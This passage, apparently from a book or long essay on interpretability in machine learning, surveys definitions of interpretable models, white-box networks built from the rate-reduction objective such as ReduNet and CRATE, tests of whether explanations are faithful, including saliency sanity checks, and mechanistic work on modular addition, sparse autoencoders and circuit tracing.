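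Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice the odd combination of rooms. The third and fourth experiments support this explanation, since the harm disappeared when people had first considered the apartments for themselves or were warned to look at the layout. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices, so a fully visible model can still be hard to use.

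These results cover one kind of model and one task, and the participants were members of the public. Judges or doctors who used the same model every day might learn not to be distracted by the numbers. The apartment also had no real price, although the prediction was clearly unreasonable. The visible formula did help the researchers choose what apartment to invent, because they could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. People with time to examine a model may therefore find weaknesses that people making quick decisions with it miss.

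### Understandable to whom

These experiments put into practice a proposal that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had made a year earlier. On their definition, a system is interpretable if it can be explained or presented to people in terms they understand. This does not settle which terms those are, and they wanted researchers to find out by experiment. They described three levels of evaluation:

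- **Real people doing the real task.** Researchers might measure whether doctors diagnose patients better with an explanation than without one. This gives the strongest evidence but costs the most.
- **Real people doing a simplified task.** Participants might predict a model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The apartment experiments belong here.
- **No people at all.** Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list. CORELS uses this measure when it charges λ for each rule.

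The last level is sound only if someone has already shown that the stand-in matches what people understand. In the apartment experiments, people could predict the two-fact formula more easily than the eight-fact one, which is some evidence that the number of inputs is a useful measure. But seeing the two-fact formula did not help them catch the model's mistake, so a measure that is good for one purpose can be poor for another.

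Doshi-Velez and Kim expected that whether a person can follow a model would depend on what that person already knows. They call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, so an explanation that uses this category contains one chunk for the clinician and perhaps two for someone else. Experts may even prefer a larger model to a smaller one if the larger one confirms facts they know.

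Eight years later, people were still arguing about the definition. *No silver bullet*, which criticises the reliance on interpretable models, observes that the term has no rigorous definition and considers a widely accepted one unlikely. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, tried to provide a formal one. They describe the model as a function m, the user's own reasoning as a function h, and a translation between the model's terms and the user's as τ. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

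τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

On the left, we run the model and translate its answer. On the right, we translate the input and let the user work out the answer. For example, a model might receive two inputs about a picture of a zero or a one, which we translate as "it is a one" and "it is red". Given a black zero, both inputs are 0 and the model outputs 1, which we translate as "even". A user who hears "not a one, not red" also concludes that the digit is even, so both routes give the same answer.

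If they agree only for some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. Checking every input is usually impossible, because even a 10-by-10 grid of black-or-white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, more than a million trillion trillion. Barbiero and colleagues therefore suggest first compressing the input into a few concepts.

But agreement doesn't guarantee that the translation is right. They give an example in which a model's Latin labels for zero and one have swapped meanings, yet both routes still lead to the correct answer about whether the digit is even. Wentworth raised the same problem about labels in causal diagrams. The basic definition also ignores what happens between input and output. It could not distinguish the orderly skull network from the disordered one if it were applied to whole networks, because they draw practically the same picture.

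Unlike Doshi-Velez and Kim, Barbiero and colleagues include the user's knowledge in the definition, as h. But h could represent what the user knew beforehand or what they have learned since. Suppose an estate agent believes that extra bathrooms add little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. If h is the agent's own valuation method, the two routes give different results for the apartment with three bathrooms, and the model is at best partly interpretable. If the agent then memorises the formula and h becomes that formula, the routes give the same result for every apartment, even though the agent still thinks the price of the three-bathroom one is absurd. Barbiero and colleagues accept that *any* function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and h, and they suggest that people could discover both by forming and testing hypotheses, as scientists do.

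## Networks derived from a mathematical principle

The definitions so far all depend on a person being able to follow the model. Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Hong Kong, uses one that does not mention such a person. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from his group, calls a network a white box if "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood", meaning that each layer approximately improves a stated objective.

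Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, complained that engineers usually find network architectures by trial and error, so nobody can say why a network has the width, depth or operations it has. They proposed first deciding what a good representation of the data would look like, then working out which network would produce it.

### Compact groups that point in different directions

A network turns each example into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Suppose the task is to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Chan and colleagues want the arrows for cats to lie along a few shared directions, the arrows for dogs to lie along a few others, and the two sets of directions to be at right angles. To measure this, they use the *coding rate*, an estimate of how many bits per example a computer would need to store the arrows to within a given error:

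R = ½ log₂ det(I + (n ÷ mε²) × ZZᵀ)

- Z is a table with a column for each example and a row for each coordinate, and Zᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.
- m is the number of examples and n is the number of coordinates.
- ε is the error we are willing to accept.
- I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere.
- det is the determinant, a measure of volume. For a two-by-two matrix, it is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two.

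The more directions the arrows spread over, the higher the rate. The *rate reduction* is the rate for all the examples minus the rates for the separate groups, with each group weighted by its share of the examples:

ΔR = R(all) − Σ (mⱼ ÷ m) × R(group j)

Here mⱼ is the number of examples in group j, and it replaces m when we calculate that group's rate. Every arrow has length 1, because otherwise a network could raise the measure just by making the arrows longer.

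For two cats and two dogs with two coordinates each, and ε² = ½, the fraction n ÷ mε² is 1 for the whole set and 2 for each group. If both cats are at (1, 0) and both dogs are at (0, 1), ZZᵀ has 2s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Adding I turns the 2s into 3s, so the determinant is 9 and the rate is ½ log₂ 9, or 1.58 bits. For the cats alone, ZZᵀ has 2 and 0 on its diagonal. Doubling the matrix and adding I changes these to 5 and 1, so the determinant is 5 and the rate is 1.16 bits. The dogs have the same rate, so the rate reduction is 1.58 − 1.16 = 0.42 bits.

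| Arrangement | Rate of all four | Weighted rate of the groups | Rate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats together, dogs together, at right angles | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 |
| Cats together, dogs together, 45 degrees apart | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.24 |
| All four in the same direction | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
| One cat and one dog in each of two directions at right angles | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

In the third row, the groups are compact but point the same way. In the last row, the examples are spread out but neither group is compact. The measure is high only when the groups are both compact and different.

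"Compact" here means that a group occupies few directions, though its members can still differ. Chan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best arrangement puts the groups at right angles, with each filling as many dimensions as it is allowed. They wanted this variety because it should preserve every difference between classes. For example, an apple differs from an orange in shape and leaves as well as colour.

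### Building the layers forwards

Each layer of ReduNet moves the arrows a small step in the direction that raises the rate reduction fastest. Calculus gives a formula for this step, in which one matrix spreads all the examples out and a further matrix for each group draws its members together. If the cats and dogs start 45 degrees apart, a step of size 0.5 turns each group by about 4 degrees, which widens the angle between them to about 53 degrees and raises the rate reduction from 0.24 to 0.30 bits.

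The matrices depend only on the examples' current positions, so an engineer can compute the first layer's matrices from the data, move the examples, compute the second layer's matrices from their new positions, and so on. Every weight has a formula, and no error signal has to travel back from the output.

A new photograph has no label, so the network has to estimate its group before it can apply the right matrix. It does this by trying each group's matrix. In the 45-degree example, the cats' matrix shrinks an arrow at (1, 0) to a length of 0.4, while the dogs' matrix stretches it to 1.44. The smaller result means the arrow fits the cats better.

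The derivation also explains some features of ordinary networks. If an object should be classified the same way wherever it appears in a picture, then shifted copies of an image belong in the same group. Chan and colleagues showed that the matrices then become convolutions, the sliding filters that NVIDIA's engineers had chosen by experiment for their steering network.

They tested ReduNet on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They built a 30-layer version from 500 images, and also trained the same architecture, with an extra output layer, using backpropagation on the full training set:

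| How they set the weights | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Built forwards, no backpropagation | 89.8% |
| Random start, then backpropagation | 93.2% |
| Built forwards, then backpropagation | 97.8% |

The first row is impressive for a network built from 50 examples of each digit, though ordinary convolutional networks had passed 99 percent on MNIST by the late 1990s. The comparison between rows is uneven, since backpropagation had far more data. The last row shows that the forward construction is a good starting point, but once backpropagation has changed the weights, the formula no longer explains their values.

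Chan and colleagues expected the basic ReduNet to work when each class has a fairly simple shape, but acknowledged that real images are much more complicated. The network sometimes needed hundreds of layers. Yu and colleagues later conceded that ReduNet had not produced competitive results on large, realistic tasks.

The rate reduction objective performs better than the network derived from it. When Chan and colleagues used the objective to train ResNet-18, an ordinary network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.0 percent, compared with 93.9 percent for the standard loss. With half the training labels corrupted, accuracy was 84.3 percent with rate reduction and 60.3 percent with the standard loss. The representation was easier to interpret, but they did not count the result as a white box because nobody had derived the network's layers from the objective.

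C.-C. Jay Kuo of the University of Southern California leads another programme that does without backpropagation. His group introduced its method in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design* (2018). *From Two-Class Linear Discriminant Analysis to Interpretable Multilayer Perceptron Design* (2020) explains that the method sets all the parameters of a convolutional network in one forward pass. The convolutional layers become a series of signal transforms, which re-express parts of an image as combinations of patterns. The layers that make the decision become a series of linear regressions. The weights that minimise each regression's squared error can be calculated exactly, so they do not need to be adjusted gradually.

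Kuo's group has used related methods to classify images, recognise three-dimensional shapes and judge gender from faces. Kuo's overview, *Green Learning* (2022), presents the programme as an alternative to deep learning that uses less energy. Kuo and Ma both reject the idea that layers have to come from trial and error, but Ma's group soon went back to backpropagation.

### CRATE and the return to backpropagation

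The Coding Rate Transformer, or CRATE, is the group's attempt to derive something like a transformer. A transformer for images cuts a photograph into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Yu and colleagues wanted the layers to increase

R(Z) − Σ R(UₖᵀZ) − λ × (number of nonzero entries in Z).

Z now holds the tokens, and the first term is again the rate of all of them together. K sets of directions, U₁ to U_K, replace the groups defined by labels. UₖᵀZ describes the tokens using only the kth set, and the second term adds up the rates for all K sets. The last term penalizes having many nonzero numbers, and λ controls the penalty's weight.

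Each layer has two steps. The first is designed to reduce the second term by compressing the tokens towards the sets of directions. The exact calculation requires a lot of computation, so Yu and colleagues use an approximation that closely resembles the attention operation in a transformer, with one attention head for each set of directions. The second step makes the tokens sparser and replaces the block of ordinary layers that follows attention in a standard transformer.

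The objective determines what a layer does with its directions, while training sets the directions themselves by backpropagation. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that sets out this approach, describes this as a clear separation between optimisation in the forward pass and learning in the backward pass. CRATE is therefore a white box in Ma's sense, even though engineers train it end to end, the method the black box complaint blames.

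Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with the vision transformer (ViT), a standard design, by training both on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained the networks further on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% | 95.5% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% | 96.6% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% | 96.8% |
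| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% | 97.2% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% | 97.2% |

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* describes CRATE and ViT networks of similar size as performing similarly. This is fair for CRATE-Base and ViT-Small, but on ImageNet the smallest ViT slightly outperforms the largest CRATE, which has more than 13 times as many parameters. After pretraining on a larger set of photographs, CRATE-Base reached 79.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet. According to an earlier paper with the same title (2023), the designers made the simplest choices available and did not try to match the best heavily engineered transformers.

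There have been several successors. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* that one of them, CRATE-α, performs much better on large vision tasks. Their own network moves the first term of the objective into the training loss and derives the layers from the other two, so it needs no separate sparsifying block. It has about 31 percent fewer parameters than CRATE and is almost as accurate, at 88.9 percent against 89.2 on CIFAR-10 and 63.5 percent against 63.6 on the harder CIFAR-100. ResNet-18 had reached 93.9 percent on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 experiments, but it learned its features from labels, which these two networks did not. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) refines the approximation in ReduNet, and *PRISM* (2026) uses rate reduction to derive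 a transformer that separates signal from noise.

This variety shows that the link between principle and network is looser than the word "derived" suggests, because an objective can explain why a layer has a certain form without showing that it had to have that form. Bai and colleagues started from almost the same objective as CRATE but got a different layer because they used a different optimisation method. They also let training adjust the numbers that balance the parts of each layer, using the derived values only as a starting point.

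### Whether trained layers improve the objective

Researchers can test the claim in Ma's definition by measuring the objective before and after each layer. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) did this for CRATE in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* and found that its attention step can do the opposite of what its designers intended.

The problem comes from the approximation. The coding rate is a sum of logarithms, one for each direction in which the tokens spread. If we call the amount of spread s, with s = 1 meaning none, then for small spreads

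log s ≈ (s − 1) − ½(s − 1)².

According to Hu and colleagues, the derivation of CRATE's attention step drops the first part and keeps the second, −½(s − 1)². This second part falls as the spread s grows, from 0 when s is 1 to −0.125 when s is 1.5 and −0.5 when s is 2. A step that lowers it therefore spreads the tokens out, which raises the coding rate that the step was meant to lower. When Hu and colleagues ran random data through 12 layers that had only this attention step, the rate rose at every layer. The formula in the longer paper by Yu and colleagues also shrinks the tokens at this point, which should work against the spreading, but the version that Hu and colleagues tested does not.

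Complete CRATE layers did better in untrained networks with random weights, where the objective improved through roughly the first nine of 12 layers and then got worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sparsifying step does some of the compression that the attention step fails to do. But as training went on, the objective got worse at almost every layer. The researchers suggest that the untrained networks compress too much, and that training restores information needed for classification. If so, backpropagation improves the network's answers partly by moving it away from the objective that is supposed to explain it.

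*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports more favourable results, with each layer consistently reducing the measures of compression and sparsity. Both findings could be correct, because Hu and colleagues measured the whole objective, including the term that rewards spreading all the tokens out. However, the justification for the design depends on the whole objective, not only on compression and sparsity.

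Hu and colleagues also trained four versions of the network from scratch:

| Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| As derived, with the dropped term | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Sign reversed, so that it does compress | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| Output matrix replaced with freely learned weights (the actual CRATE) | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Correcting the sign helped, which supports the theory. But the two most accurate versions, one of which CRATE's designers used, include changes that do not follow from the objective. Hu and colleagues say that the free weights make the network less mathematically interpretable.

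They also found evidence that the objective matters. Among networks of the same width, it was the best of the measures they tried at predicting how much worse a network would do on new images than on its training images. Adding it to the training loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. They caution that these were small experiments on one family of networks.

### What a layer is for and what it has learned

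If the approximations were perfect and every trained layer improved the objective, we would know what each layer was for, but we still might not know what it had learned about cats. An attention head in CRATE compresses tokens towards directions learned during training. Those directions might correspond to ears and fur, or to the sofas on which people tend to photograph their cats, and the derivation would be the same in either case.

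As with Wentworth's causal diagram, we could relabel the groups in the four-arrow example as repaid and unpaid loans without changing any of the numbers. A network that separated the two groups might rely on postcodes, and the derivation would not show this. In Florian Boge's terms, the derivation helps explain how the network works but reveals little about what it has learned.

ReduNet has an advantage over CRATE here because its weights, as well as its architecture, come from a formula. An engineer can trace any weight back to the examples that produced it, and if the data were a short table with named columns, the first layer might be readable. But when the inputs are pixels and the network has 30 layers, an engineer can know the formula for a weight and still be far from knowing what it responds to.

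Ma and his colleagues have looked for meaningful content in trained networks. In the ResNet-18 trained with rate reduction, Chan and colleagues took the groups for birds and ships, found the ten strongest directions within each group, and displayed the photographs that best matched each direction. They present the results as evidence that the network preserves the variety within a class. Yu and colleagues examined CRATE's attention maps, which show how strongly the network relates one part of an image to others. They report that segmentation emerges in these maps, which means they mark out objects in the image. They also claim that CRATE's internal representations have much clearer meanings than those of black-box transformers.

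This evidence is relevant, and derived layers may turn out to be easier to study. But the evidence comes from inspecting the networks after training, and Yu and colleagues themselves call this part of their work post hoc interpretability. They found that a head picked out an animal by looking at the maps, not from the objective. Researchers can examine an ordinary transformer in the same way. Hu and colleagues point out that attention maps in standard vision transformers also become interpretable under DINO, a training method that uses no labels, so a network can develop such maps without layers derived from a principle.

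## Accounts of the mechanism inside a trained network

Some researchers take a trained network as it is and try to discover what it does. They call a network interpretable if someone can give a true account of how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Pomerleau gave a rough account of this kind when he traced the swerve at the bridge to the grass. The network doesn't have to be simple enough for a person to simulate, and its layers don't have to follow from a formula. The difficulty is checking that the account is true.

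### Convincing explanations and true ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For example, a component added to a model and trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce sentences that sound like good reasons, but nothing in this training requires those sentences to reflect what the model computed.

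A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in a courtroom, because a clumsy one would at least make a judge cautious. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and a convincing but false explanation of it, may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

An explanation can help people with a task without being faithful, so helpfulness can't be used to pick out faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words in the text when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would improve people's performance, because a highlighted comma would make them suspicious, yet every highlight would be a false claim about what the model relied on. People also can't judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation, because they would have to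 know already how the model worked, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. The orderly and disordered skull networks, which draw almost the same picture, are a counterexample.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reasons about them similarly.
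- Each part of the input contributes independently, so erasing the parts that an explanation marks as important should change the prediction. This is doubtful for a phrase like "not bad", in which the effect of each word depends on the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought nobody would ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, because any explanation simplifies. They wanted researchers to measure whether an explanation is faithful *enough* for a particular model, task or kind of input. Researchers still have no agreed way to do this. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

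### Maps that survive the loss of the network

Saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, show how much the two qualities can differ. The simplest kind extends backpropagation to the pixels, calculating how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps are often noisy, so researchers invented variants that look cleaner. One variant, Guided Backprop, replaces negative values with zero as the calculation passes back through each ReLU.

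In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting at the output. One test image showed a junco, a small bird. A network with random weights can't recognise a junco, so a map that reflected what the network had learned should change drastically as the weights were replaced. The simple gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backprop hardly changed.

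In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks could memorise their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The Guided Backprop map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. They also noticed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures. People may have trusted these maps because they expect a good explanation to trace the outline of the object in the image.

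Yona and Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of images could have produced this result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so highlighting it could be correct for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ for the two networks. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backprop then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

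This shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld knew the correct maps only because they had designed the tasks, and they concluded that such tests are too easy to pass to show which method is better. The original warning still applies to an ordinary photograph of a bird. If a network that had learned nothing would give the same map, the map is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

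### Explanations that are false on purpose

Rudin objected that post hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Fleisher (2022) examines a broader version, which he calls the rationalisation objection. Many methods explain a black box by building a separate, simpler model, which computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. The objection is that such a model probably can't provide much understanding.

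Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the inference, because good scientific models have the same faults. His main example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted each other. No real gas is like this, but the law is roughly accurate in a wide range of circumstances, and students who learn it understand gases better than they did before.

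Deliberate falsehoods of this kind are called idealisations, and Fleisher describes three ways they help. They make a model simple enough to use. They can show what doesn't matter, as the gas law does by leaving out attraction between molecules. They can also isolate one cause among many. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists used a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually, which let them concentrate on the long-term benefits of sharing.

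He argues that LIME, a popular explanation method, can help in the same ways. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records the black box's outputs, and fits a linear model to them. Suppose a network turns down a loan applicant who has few debts. If a slightly higher income would have reversed the decision but slightly smaller debts would have made no difference, LIME might give debt a weight of zero. That weight is wrong for the network in general, because a very large debt would matter a great deal, but the applicant can still learn from the explanation what to change.

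Fleisher's reply defeats the claim that post hoc explanations can never provide much understanding, but it can't show that a particular explanation does. Physicists know when the gas law breaks down and have a more accurate equation to compare it with, whereas someone who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how far to trust it. Fleisher himself says that the three benefits are evidence of an idealisation only if the model also succeeds in other ways, such as by making useful predictions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also defends idealised explanations but looks for a way to separate them from deceptive ones. A map that would look the same for a ruined network is deceptive if someone presents it as evidence of what the network learned.

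### What makes an account mechanistic

LIME describes how a network responds to changes in its input, without describing what happens inside. Mechanistic interpretability aims to do the latter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the study of explanations of neural networks that have four properties:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network itself, and not about a larger system that uses it. A chatbot might also search the web, for example, and an account of the network alone would leave this out.
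- *Ontic*: everything the explanation refers to is real. A pen didn't fall off a desk because the aether pushed it, since there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: the explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" only states a law, whereas "heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which pushes them further apart" describes a mechanism.
- *Falsifiable*: an experiment could show that the explanation is wrong.

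They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer. If we used the trained skull network as a model of the evolved one, it would be almost perfect by the first standard and poor by the second.

A good explanation needs more than explanatory faithfulness. A complete record of a network's calculations is perfectly faithful but no more illuminating than Weinberg's mountain of computer tape. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress what the network does into a form people can use. The best explanation therefore depends on which concepts a person has and what they want to use the explanation for. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more detail than someone who only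 wants to steer it roughly.

### Adding numbers by turning them into angles

The best-known complete explanation of this kind is of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after 112, much as hours start over on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

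The researchers found that the network treats each number as an angle. With a modulus of 5, for example, each step is a fifth of a full turn, or 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288 degrees. These add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2. This is the right answer because 3 + 4 = 7, which is 2 more than 5.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combines the two numbers using products, as in these formulas:

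cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 3 and 4, the first formula gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 144 degrees:

| Possible answer | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|
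| 0 | 0° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 144° | 1 |
| 3 | 216° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 288° | −0.81 |

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, only slightly below the right answer. The network widens this gap by doing the calculation with several different step sizes and adding up the scores. A wrong answer may score almost as high as the right one with one step size, but it scores much lower with another.

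Nanda and colleagues found the repeating patterns of sines and cosines in the network's weights and activity. When they removed different components of the activity, the network failed without the few step sizes in their account but still worked without the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this account as an example of an explanatorily faithful one. They add that some other mechanistic explanations are less faithful, because the network performs worse when researchers replace part of it with the explanation.

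Most readers find the account satisfying because they learned trigonometry at school. Someone who had never heard of a cosine could check all the multiplications and still not know why they give the right answer. Learning trigonometry could help that person understand the account, but it would not make the account any truer.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks sometimes learn a different algorithm for modular addition. They called this algorithm the "pizza" and the previous one the "clock". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them.

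The halfway point between 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees. Doubling this gives 504 degrees, which again leads to 2. The halfway point between 1 and 4 lies at 0 degrees, which stays at 0 when doubled. This is correct because 1 + 4 = 5, which shares a position with 0. A direction of 180 degrees would have given the same answer, because doubling it makes a full turn. The network can therefore treat opposite slices of the circle alike, hence the name.

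The two algorithms give the same answers, but researchers can tell them apart by their scores. The point halfway between 3 and 4 is 0.81 from the centre, but the point halfway between 1 and 4 is only 0.31 from it, because 1 and 4 are further apart on the circle. A pizza network's scores therefore depend on the distance between the two numbers, while a clock network's do not. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can determine which algorithm it learns, and that a network can run several algorithms side by side. An explanation that fits one network's answers perfectly may therefore be wrong about another network trained on the same examples.

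### Looking for features in language models

It is much harder to do this for a language model, partly because superposition makes individual neurons poor units to study. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find better ones. It converts a layer's activity into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from the list. Training looks for the lowest value of

rebuilding error + λ × total of the numbers in the list.

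The three features A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart on two neurons. If the activity is (1, 0), an autoencoder can rebuild it using A at strength 1. It can also use A at strength 2 with B and C each at strength 1, because B and C together cancel one of A's two units. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers who use this penalty assume that few features are active at once and that each one corresponds to a direction. If a model doesn't represent things that way, the autoencoder may return a tidy list of features that misdescribes the model.

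In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic applied autoencoders with up to 34 million features to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour.

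But the method has many problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, lists features that are never active, duplicate features, features that split into several, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last problem is particularly awkward for anyone who thinks the features are real parts of the model.

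*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test much like the one that Guided Backprop had failed. It reports that autoencoders found features in random transformers that scored about as high on an automated measure of interpretability as those in trained ones. A high score on such a measure therefore can't show that the model learned a feature. Interventions like the one on the bridge feature are better evidence of learning.

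Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also got a negative result when they tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the model's activity worked better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. If autoencoders had found the model's real units, we might have expected them to do better. But the result doesn't prove that the features were unfaithful, since a true account can be less useful than a crude detector for a particular job.

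### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from one to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tried to trace those steps. They trained a set of sparse features to imitate what some of the model's layers compute, giving them a more readable replacement model. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and added a correction for the replacement's errors. Then they calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew the strongest connections as a graph.

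One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers checked this by swapping the Texas features for California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". The graph alone would have been weaker evidence, because it describes a replacement model that might reach the same answers in a different way from the original.

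Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come mostly from these successes, and even there the graphs show only part of the mechanism. They don't explain, for instance, why attention heads attend to some words and not others. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of what was satisfying, so they may have accepted some incomplete graphs and rejected accurate ones that were hard to understand.

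Reviews of the field have been cautious. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concluded that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of the hoped-for benefits. More than a year later, Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

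### Whether people could learn every concept a network uses

The graphs might have failed on the other three-quarters of prompts because the tools are immature, or because the model was doing something that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the whole field depends on the second possibility being rare. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a system like this, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and tools to help with memory and calculation.

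Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks use concepts that people don't, and claim only that people could learn them. They present this as a conjecture and offer no argument for it. They also restrict it to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", but leave the definition of the class to future work. Until someone defines the class, a defender of the conjecture could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the system falls outside it.

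An *alien concept* would count against the principle. This is a concept that is important to a network's behaviour but that people could never understand, however well it was explained. A feature with no human name isn't enough, because people can invent a name and learn to use it. Repeated failure to explain a model would be some evidence of an alien concept, but it would be hard to tell whether the failure was due to a lack of skill instead.

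A mathematical result might be more decisive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a human-readable explanation to be relatively short and to grow more slowly than the number of parameters, so a proof that some important behaviour has no explanation that short would be a serious problem for them. However, length may be the wrong test, since the imaginary Python chatbot could fail it even though people could read it one entry at a time.

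### Whether two accounts of one network can both be correct

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation for researchers to look for. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, a network that makes accurate predictions about new cases probably reflects some of the world's structure, and an account that correctly predicts the activity in every layer of a network probably resembles what the network really does.

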